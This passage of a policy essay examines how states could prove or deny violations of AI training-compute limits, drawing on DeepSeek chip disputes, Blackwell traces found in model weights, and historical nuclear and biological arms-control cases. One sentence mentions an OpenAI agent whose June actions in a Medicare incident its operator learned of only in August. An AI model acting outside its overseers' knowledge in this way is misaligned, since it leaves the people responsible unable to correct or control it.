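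The type of chip also matters legally. The United States had allowed Nvidia to sell H800s and H20s to China for a time but restricted the H100 since 2022. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. A few months later, DeepSeek acknowledged in material published with a paper in *Nature* that it also owned older A100 chips and had used them in preparatory work for R1.

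In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors in May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says the company has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, according to OKDiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* (2026). He also says Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 chips. The company has not confirmed the transcript. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham cite a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek paused a fundraising round after the leak, which suggests that the meeting took place but does not show that the transcript is accurate.

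None of these estimates contradicts the V3 report, because a company with 50,000 chips can still use 2,048 of them for one run. A larger stock would have left plenty of chips for the experiments that the report excluded. The company could also have carried out a much larger run in secret, since 20,000 H100-equivalents could repeat V3's final training in under six days.

### The accusation over Blackwell chips

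In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to ship to China. The official thought the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia and expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of their use, according to Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

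DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. China's embassy in Washington criticised American export controls in general, and the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, said she was not aware of the circumstances. Neither reply addressed whether the chips were in Inner Mongolia. No evidence had been published either, so outsiders had little to go on besides trust in the official.

When DeepSeek released the model, V4, in April, it emphasised that it had optimised it for Huawei's chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had done some of the training on those chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham point out that "training" covers several stages. They found that DeepSeek's Huawei chips could plausibly handle much of its post-training, but found no proof that DeepSeek had used them for V4's pre-training. DeepSeek could have used Blackwells for pre-training and Huawei's chips afterwards, in which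 case both accounts would be partly right.

Washington's later decisions did little to show how strong its evidence was. In June a panel of American agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, 2026). A government that suspected a treaty violation might also stay quiet for diplomatic reasons, or make an accusation on weak evidence to apply pressure.

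### Traces of the chips in published models

Technical evidence came in November 2026 from UnemploymentLabs, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue. The group searched the weights of Chinese models for traces of the hardware used to train them.

Before training begins, software fills a new model with random numbers, using an algorithm that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. The software divides this work among the chip's processor cores, so the arrangement of the numbers depends on the number of cores. Training changes most of the numbers but leaves a few almost unchanged. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), the researchers searched about six trillion combinations of seeds and chip configurations for ones that reproduced the surviving numbers.

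They found matches with Blackwell chips in six models from four companies:

| Processor cores | Nvidia chips | Matching models |
|---|---|---|
| 132 | H100, H800, H200 | earlier models from the same companies |
| 148 | B200, B300 (Blackwell) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 |
| 152 | GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro, Ling-3.1-flash |

The group also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026). A method that was wrong 10% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of passing that test, so the result is encouraging but not decisive. The tests on real chips are more convincing. A B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of numbers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 445 of them bit for bit, while an H100 could not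 reproduce them. A search through trillions of combinations may produce weak matches by chance, but it is very unlikely to produce hundreds of exact ones.

Outside confirmation is still limited. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but he has not named them, and a Chinese official could object that they work for DeepSeek's competitors. Soha cites a 14 November analysis that found that the public code included data for only five sets of weights and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

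Even if the matches are correct, they identify only the chips that created the initial numbers. A developer can create a model on one machine and train it on another. The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes the researchers as writing that their findings "do not establish where the chips were located" or whether anyone had broken export controls. The researchers also estimated how many chips the companies had used but were not confident in their estimates.

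The study therefore supports the official's accusation that DeepSeek had used Blackwells, but not the claim about Inner Mongolia. It also supports part of an accusation against Moonshot, the developer of Kimi. The White House had accused Moonshot in July in a case involving GB300 servers and Thailand, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). The match for Kimi K3 is consistent with GB300s, but it cannot distinguish them from GB200s or show that they were in Thailand. The method also cannot resolve the older argument over V3, because H800s and H100s leave the same trace.

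The traces would be only indirect evidence of whether a training run exceeded a limit measured in FLOP. They could contradict a state's claim about which chips it had used, but they do not record how long those chips ran. They are also available only when a developer publishes its weights.

### Accusations of distillation

American companies have also accused DeepSeek of training on their models' outputs. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of this. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek.

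DeepSeek gave its most detailed answer in the material published with the *Nature* paper. It denied deliberately training V3's base model on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which could have influenced V3 indirectly. Such influence would explain some similarities between the models without any secret copying, but not fraudulent accounts.

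Anthropic and DeepSeek each hold evidence that the other cannot examine. Anthropic's account records can show who asked what, if it has identified the users correctly, and DeepSeek's training data would show whether it used the answers. If exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens, 150,000 of them would total 750 million tokens, or 0.005% of the text used to train V3. Training on them would add little to a run's total FLOP, so they would matter to a compute limit mainly under a counting rule like Aguirre's.

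### A smuggling case that ended in guilty pleas

Some narrower accusations, about chip smuggling, have led to guilty pleas in criminal court. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and illegal exports. According to the US Justice Department, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going. Investigators traced more than $50 million in payments from China.

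In this case, investigators could compare the shipping papers with the goods and the payments, and the accused admitted the offence. The American investigators could obtain company and bank records because the business was in Texas. A foreign monitor investigating a state's own project would have those powers only if an agreement granted them.

The guilty pleas also do not establish how the chips were used. The charges concerned exports, so prosecutors did not have to show that anyone had trained a model with them. At about $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips, enough to repeat V3's final training run in a little over three weeks.

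### Four kinds of denial

A state accused of secretly training a military model could deny that the run took place, and if the model was unreleased, there would be no weights to examine for traces of the chips used. None of the Chinese companies could plausibly deny their training runs, because they had published the models. An innocent state would also struggle to clear itself, because if inspectors found nothing at one site, the accuser could claim that the run had happened elsewhere.

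A state could instead admit to a run but claim it was smaller than alleged. Outsiders could test DeepSeek's claim about V3 because the company had published the number of active parameters, tokens and chip-hours. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used to train Kimi K3. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assumed 35 trillion tokens, the figure for another company's model, and estimated 2.4×10^25 FLOP. With 25 trillion tokens, the estimate would fall to about 1.7×10^25. If the limit were 2×10^25, whether Moonshot appeared to have broken it would depend on which token count was assumed.

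The other model was LongCat 2.0, which the Chinese company Meituan says it trained on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculated that the run needed about 10^25 FLOP and would have taken roughly 33 days, and they considered the claim technically feasible. They had to assume how efficiently the chips ran, because Meituan disclosed neither that nor the run's actual duration. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026), a Hugging Face audit of 4,000 popular models, found that developers seldom disclose even which chips they used. A developer's failure to disclose such details is therefore weak evidence of a violation unless an agreement requires disclosure.

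A state could also accept the facts and argue that the run was permitted, as Nvidia did when it defended DeepSeek's H800s. For Blackwells, the argument depends on where the chips were and who controlled them. The American rules that generally let Chinese companies rent chips abroad appear to cover Blackwells too, according to Tom's Hardware's report on the UnemploymentLabs study. Stanciuc reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (2026) that American officials also feared a gap in the rules had let Chinese firms buy Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries, and that they issued guidance to close it. A Blackwell trace in a model cannot show whether a lease or a purchase through a subsidiary was permitted. The accuser would need contracts and shipping records, and both governments would have to agree on what the rules allowed at the time.

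Finally, a government could claim that it did not know about the run. Mao's reply in February came close to this. Such a claim can be true, because even a company may be slow to discover what its own systems have done. OpenAI learned only in August 2026 what one of its AI agents had done in June in an incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent did not carry out a forbidden training run, so the incident is evidence only of delayed knowledge. But a similar delay could matter for a training limit, since 100,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

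A company would find it harder to overlook a run of that size than the actions of a single agent, because somebody has to reserve the chips and pay for the electricity. Its government could more easily miss the run, especially if the law did not require the company to report it. An agreement could hold states responsible for every run on their territory, whether or not they knew about it. The accuser would still care whether the government had ordered the run, because a secret state project would cast doubt on the government's other declarations. If the company had acted alone, the response might be better domestic enforcement.

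## Disputed violations in nuclear and biological arms control

No government has yet had to prove that another broke a limit on AI training, but nuclear and biological treaties have led to many accusations of secret violations. Some took more than a decade to settle, and others are still open.

### Nuclear tests and small tremors

In early 1963 seismologists could not always distinguish an underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake at a distance, so a ban on all nuclear tests seemed to require visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that these numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept rather than seismology, and that every visit was also an opportunity for espionage.

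Suppose, for illustration, that there were 100 ambiguous tremors a year and five of them were secret tests. Three inspections chosen at random would have a 14% chance of including at least one test, and seven would have a 31% chance. Inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors, but either number would still leave considerable doubt. The talks failed to produce a full ban, and the treaty signed that August left underground tests legal.

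Governments can agree that an explosion was nuclear and still dispute its size. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. From 1984 the Reagan administration alleged that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, citing the strength of the seismic waves. But the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries these waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a formula based on Nevada's tests could overstate the size of a Soviet explosion roughly threefold. In 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the measurements were consistent with compliance. That year, each country measured an explosion at the other's site. Estimating training compute from a model's test scores has a similar weakness, because outsiders do not know well how scores relate to compute.

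### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China has signed the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions of any size. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated the treaty. In 2019 the State Department had expressed concerns about Chinese testing without alleging a violation.

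Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, put the magnitude of the 2020 signal at about 2.75. China's tests at Lop Nur, its main test site, measured between 4.9 and 6.5 in the 1990s, according to RCTWG (2026), a Californian group that educates the public about earthquakes. Each unit of magnitude means a tenfold change in ground motion, so the 2020 signal had about 140 times less ground motion than the weakest of those tests.

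DiNanno's explanation was decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle it. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that the most effective decoupling on record, in a salt dome, reduced the apparent size of a test by a factor of 70. The report's estimate for rock like that at Lop Nur was a factor of 20 to 40, which would make a 300-ton explosion look like one of 8 to 15 tons. The treaty's monitoring network is designed to identify explosions from about 500 tons upwards, although old recordings of a known test site can help it recognise much smaller explosions there. According to the same report, a violator would have trouble predicting how well the muffling would work.

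On 6 February the network's operator, CTBTO (2026), reported that it had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On 17 February CTBTO (2026) reported two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, and said its data alone were not enough to identify their cause with confidence. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) quotes both statements. The two statements are compatible, because a network can record an event too small to identify, but China's defenders can quote the first and its accusers the second.

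The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found that the seismic waves from the alleged Chinese nuclear test in 2020 resembled those of an explosion. But Ben Dando, its head of seismology, told NPR (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*) that the signal was weak, came from a single station and could have been natural. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no conclusive evidence for or against the accusation. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, lists three remaining possibilities: a test could have been too small for the monitoring network to detect, the network's analysts could have missed it, or there was no test.

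China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing. The timing made this reply somewhat more credible, because President Trump had announced in October 2025 that American tests would resume "on an equal basis", and DiNanno mentioned that announcement just before he described the alleged Chinese tests.

The treaty provides for inspections in such cases, but it cannot enter into force until nine more countries ratify it, including the United States and China. By September 2026 the two governments were discussing the matter confidentially, and the United States proposed installing seismic and radiation sensors, according to Kommersant's *WSJ*, a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report. China still denied the accusation. On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear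 tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the experiment to the kind of muffled test that China is accused of conducting. The experiment may help analysts interpret future ambiguous signals, but it cannot add to the recordings from 2020.

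### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. Research on vaccines and defences therefore remains legal but can require the same pathogens and equipment as weapons research. The convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and at about the same time began a large expansion of its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines.

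In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. In March 1980 the United States publicly raised the possibility that the laboratory had released the germs. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. This was plausible, since anthrax occurs naturally in livestock in the region, and some Western scientists accepted it, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. Investigators could have told the two explanations apart by finding out whether victims had inhaled the germs or eaten them, but the doctors and their records were in the Soviet Union.

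Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. American and British experts visited several sites in 1991, where their hosts still insisted that the work was defensive. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme and attributed the outbreak to the military. Meselson, who had found the meat story credible, led a team to the city, mapped where the victims had been, and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The team published its conclusion in 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak.

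The admission left some questions unresolved because Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to the foreign visits it agreed to in 1992, and Russian officials later retreated from parts of Yeltsin's account.

In this case, the permitted work gave the Soviet government an innocent explanation for nearly everything an outsider might notice. Research exemptions in an AI agreement could make violations hard to detect in the same way.

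### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new radars for early warning of missile attack only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. The rule was meant to prevent either side from building radars that could guide a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was hundreds of kilometres inside the border and faced north-east across Siberia.

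The dispute was about the radar's purpose, since nobody could deny that it existed. The Soviet government said it would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed. American analysts replied that its location and design made much more sense for detecting missiles. In January 1984 the US government called the radar "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later it dropped the qualifier. The Soviets made counter-accusations about American radars in Greenland and Britain.

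In September 1987 the Soviet government let a group of American congressmen tour the unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk. The visit supported doubts that the radar was suited to guiding a missile defence, but it did not end the dispute. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to dismantle the radar, and in October 1989 he told the Soviet parliament that it had violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Later accounts suggest that planners chose the site partly because building in the far north would have cost more. The United States was right about the violation, but those who thought the radar was the start of a nationwide missile defence had probably misread the motive.

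Governments could have the same kind of argument about a suspected training site. Both might accept that a building holds 100,000 AI chips and disagree only about whether the chips are training a model. Experts could compare the radar's fixed shape and direction with its stated purpose, but the same chips can run a chatbot one day and train a forbidden model the next.

### Iran's enrichment site at Fordow

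Centrifuges can enrich uranium to the few per cent used in nuclear power stations or to the level usually used in weapons, about 90%. On 21 September 2009 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later the American, British and French leaders revealed that the plant was inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom, and that their intelligence agencies had been watching it for some time.

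Iran said it wanted the plant as a backup in case its main one was bombed. The Western governments pointed out that about 3,000 centrifuges were too few to supply a power station but enough to make material for a bomb. The IAEA held that Iran should have reported the plant as soon as it decided to build it, but Iran said it had withdrawn from that rule in 2007 and only had to give notice 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Iran also said that work began in the second half of 2007, but the IAEA had satellite images showing construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006.

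Inspectors entered Iran's Fordow enrichment plant in October 2009, confirming its existence within weeks of its disclosure, but its purpose was never settled. In 2018 Israel took documents from an archive in Tehran that, according to Israeli and American analysts, describe a plan to produce weapons-grade uranium at the plant. Iran dismissed them as forgeries. In January 2023 inspectors found particles there enriched to 83.7%, well above the 60% Iran had declared. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations, and the IAEA later found nothing that contradicted this.

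The United States bombed Fordow in June 2025, three months after its director of national intelligence told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. It therefore attacked without agreement, even within its own government, that Iran was making a bomb.

The delays in the four disputes were similar:

| Case | Start | Public accusation | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged Chinese test | June 2020 | February 2026 | none, China denies it |
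| Soviet biological weapons | illegal from 1975 | March 1980, over Sverdlovsk | 1992 |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | about 1979 | January 1984 | October 1989 |
| Fordow | between 2002 and 2007 | September 2009 | plant reported in 2009, weapons purpose denied |

Accusations took between two and seven years to become public, and the two Soviet admissions came six and twelve years after that. Slow detection could be good enough for a radar that is still unfinished, and therefore harmless, after four years, but a forbidden training run could finish within days.

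### Why an innocent state may refuse inspectors

Refusing an inspection can make a state look guilty even when it has no active weapons programme, as happened in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq repeatedly obstructed United Nations inspectors, and American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons of mass destruction, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors to protect himself. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. To rule out hidden weapons, inspectors had to visit his palaces and question the security office that both concealed weapons programmes and guarded his life. The resulting doubt about Iraq's weapons contributed to the invasion of 2003.

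Coe and Vaynman generalise from this. An agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but monitoring can also reveal secrets that would help the other side in a war or an arms race. Their model gives the first condition as an inequality, here in slightly simplified notation:

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect one that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by having an agreement, and G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than if caught and punished. The effort costs k, and δ, slightly less than one, discounts the future. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is the expected gain.

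Monitors have to inspect more closely as the advantage from cheating, G, grows. With invented values of δ = 0.99, λ = 0.2, S = 10 and k = 1, they need at least a 37% chance of detection per period if G is 30, and at least 87% if G is 50.

The second condition sets an upper limit on τ. Beyond some level of access, the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If this limit is lower than the level needed to deter cheating, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

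The model assumes that there are no false alarms and that everyone learns at once when a secret effort succeeds. Both assumptions would be doubtful for AI. A government could keep a finished AI model secret for months. If success stayed secret, the cheater would be punished only if monitors caught the effort before it succeeded, so the λ inside the brackets would disappear. The required chance of detection in the first example would then rise from 37% to about 62%. In the second, even certain detection of unfinished efforts would not be enough. This rough adaptation of the model shows why a training limit might need closer monitoring than limits on the weapons Coe and Vaynman had in mind.

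Their historical evidence fits the theory fairly well. Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards. They failed to limit armies and air forces, because that would have required inspections, and Britain feared inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. The 1987 treaty succeeded partly because its inspections were narrower. At one Soviet missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

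Domestic politics is a rival explanation for why such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block an agreement only because governments refuse the monitoring that would satisfy the hawks. That seems too simple for the 1963 talks, where opponents of a ban could always imagine a test hidden well enough to escape monitoring.

### How the theory applies to AI

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later examined which technologies make this conflict worst. They considered how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely integrated.

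Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 technologies and found the prospects for arms control worst where civilian and military uses are similar and the technology is so widely used that inspections would expose much of a state's armed forces. Cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology have both problems. The main exception was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no means of verification. Nuclear technology also has similar civilian and military uses, but it is largely confined to specialised sites, so states can let inspectors into an enrichment plant without exposing the rest of their armed forces. They expect military AI to fall into the worst group and suggest regulating what states do with it instead of what they possess.

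Daley places the computing behind frontier models somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. A large cluster is a visible industrial installation, which makes it easier to monitor. But it may also serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, so an inspector checking the size of a training run might learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips and where the bottlenecks are.

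NIPP, an American defence think tank, goes further and considers it a mistake to apply arms control's method of counting and capping weapons to AI at all, because AI is a general-purpose technology. This objection is stronger against controls on everything a model might do than against limits on large training runs, because monitors can still count chips.

Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare training runs above a certain size in advance and let each other monitor them. The agreement would be meant to give warning and would not cap training. That warning might appeal to both governments if neither was sure of keeping a lead, but a country that expected a decisive and lasting advantage would have little reason to join.

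Daley mainly worries that attempts to fix one problem make another worse. A government that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents at home use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of espionage. Better AI could worsen this cycle, because software that finds a hidden training run in power data can also infer a laboratory's research schedule from the same data. The inspected state has to consider what future software might extract from records it hands over today.

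Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. Monitoring equipment should separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the equipment collected, kept and disclosed. The 1987 missile sensor did something similar. An equivalent for AI might confirm that a training run stayed below 10^25 FLOP without revealing the model, the data or the method. Cankaya proposes network taps and sealed checking rooms for this purpose.

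Nobody knows whether filterability would work against a determined state, and Daley calls it a conjecture. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six verification tasks, but these were much narrower than verifying a whole data centre. No filter could stop an intelligence agency from combining the permitted answer with satellite images and spies' reports. Daley therefore suggests that the two countries test equipment together before they negotiate. Scientists spent two decades doing this for the nuclear test ban.

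### How much proof a response needs

The right standard of proof depends on what a government plans to do. Suppose acting against a real violation would prevent harm B, and acting against an innocent state would cause harm C. If p is the chance that the violation is real, acting is worthwhile when:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

The table uses invented costs and sets B at 100 for every response, which flatters the mild ones.

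| Response | Harm if the state is innocent | Minimum chance of a real violation |
|---|---|---|
| Private request for an explanation | 1 | 1% |
| Short-notice inspection | 10 | 9% |
| Trade penalties | 50 | 33% |
| Covert sabotage | 100 | 50% |
| Military strike | 900 | 90% |

An alarm with an 8% chance of being right, as in one of the earlier false-alarm calculations, would justify a question but not quite an inspection. Two governments can accept the same evidence and still disagree about the response, because one may worry more about missing a violation and the other about acting on a false alarm.

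Treaties have usually started at the top of this scale. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created a private commission for complaints about their arms agreements. It dealt with several problems in the 1970s, including American covers over missile silos that blocked the view of Soviet satellites. It could not resolve the Krasnoyarsk dispute, in which the Soviet Union would have had to give up a large and expensive radar station.

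Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a member can demand a "challenge inspection" of almost any site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the governing council vote to stop it within 12 hours, and inspectors should be inside the site within about five days. The host may cover equipment or restrict access to protect unrelated secrets. The nuclear test ban treaty, by contrast, requires 30 of its council's 51 members to approve an inspection. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China could each veto an inspection.

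No state is known to have used a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments may fear making a false accusation, provoking retaliation or exposing a secret source. An inspection that finds nothing would also embarrass the accuser without proving the accused innocent, since the evidence may have been moved. A five-day delay before inspectors gain access is adequate at a chemical plant, where contaminated pipes can still provide evidence, but a training run may be over by then.

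*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a very different deterrent. It was written by Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, then the head of Scale AI. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival gain control of overwhelmingly powerful AI. The attacks could begin with spying and covert interference with training and escalate to cyberattacks on power supplies or missile strikes on data centres. If every major power expects this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

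The threat of attack needs no treaty or consent, which is its main advantage over a challenge inspection. It could also work quickly. But a state that acts on a mistaken suspicion has attacked an innocent country, and it may have to decide without seeing inside the building. Critics such as the forecaster Peter Wildeford object that AI progress is much harder to observe than a missile launch. A government might mistake a commercial project for a bid for dominance, or notice a real bid too late.

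Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to such criticism later in 2025, arguing that deterrence has long worked without perfectly clear red lines and that rivals can clarify theirs by talking. The original proposal also calls for more transparency and for AI-assisted inspections, partly to keep ordinary data centres from becoming targets.

This is a reasonable reply, but it makes sabotage much less of an alternative to verification. If states need inspections to avoid attacking the wrong site, they again face the conflict between transparency and secrecy. The threat of sabotage might even worsen that conflict, because a map of a rival's data centres, power lines and cooling plants is useful to both inspectors and saboteurs.

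Daley prefers graduated consequences agreed in advance, such as closer inspection or suspended access to each other's markets. These would be easier to reverse after a mistake, but less likely to deter a government that believed a secret model could give it a lasting lead.

### What computing does not leave behind

Much of the evidence in the historical cases was physical and lasted for years. Soviet pathologists in Sverdlovsk quietly preserved the victims' tissue, which showed that they had inhaled the anthrax. In 1998 American researchers found DNA from several strains in the tissue, which would be unusual in a natural outbreak. In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before letting inspectors take samples. The inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium, and Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there. Even good physical evidence needed interpretation, since some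 of the particles had come from Pakistan on imported equipment.

A training run leaves no such trace on the chips. Once an operator has wiped the chips' memory, those that trained a forbidden model look the same as those that answered customers' questions. The heat from the run is gone within hours. The remaining evidence consists of electricity records, the memories of the staff, any logs that nobody deleted, and the model itself.

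Inspections after a suspected violation are therefore much less useful for AI than for uranium or anthrax. Monitors would have to record evidence while the chips were running and store it where the operator could not alter it. An undeclared site would have no such record, so proof of a violation there would probably have to come from an informant or a stolen copy of the model. The Soviet biological weapons program shows that an informant can be enough, but Pasechnik defected more than fourteen years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force.

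It would also be hard to confirm that a violator had corrected the violation. Satellites could observe the Soviet Union dismantling the Krasnoyarsk radar, but a government that admitted to a forbidden training run could delete the model in front of inspectors and secretly keep a copy.
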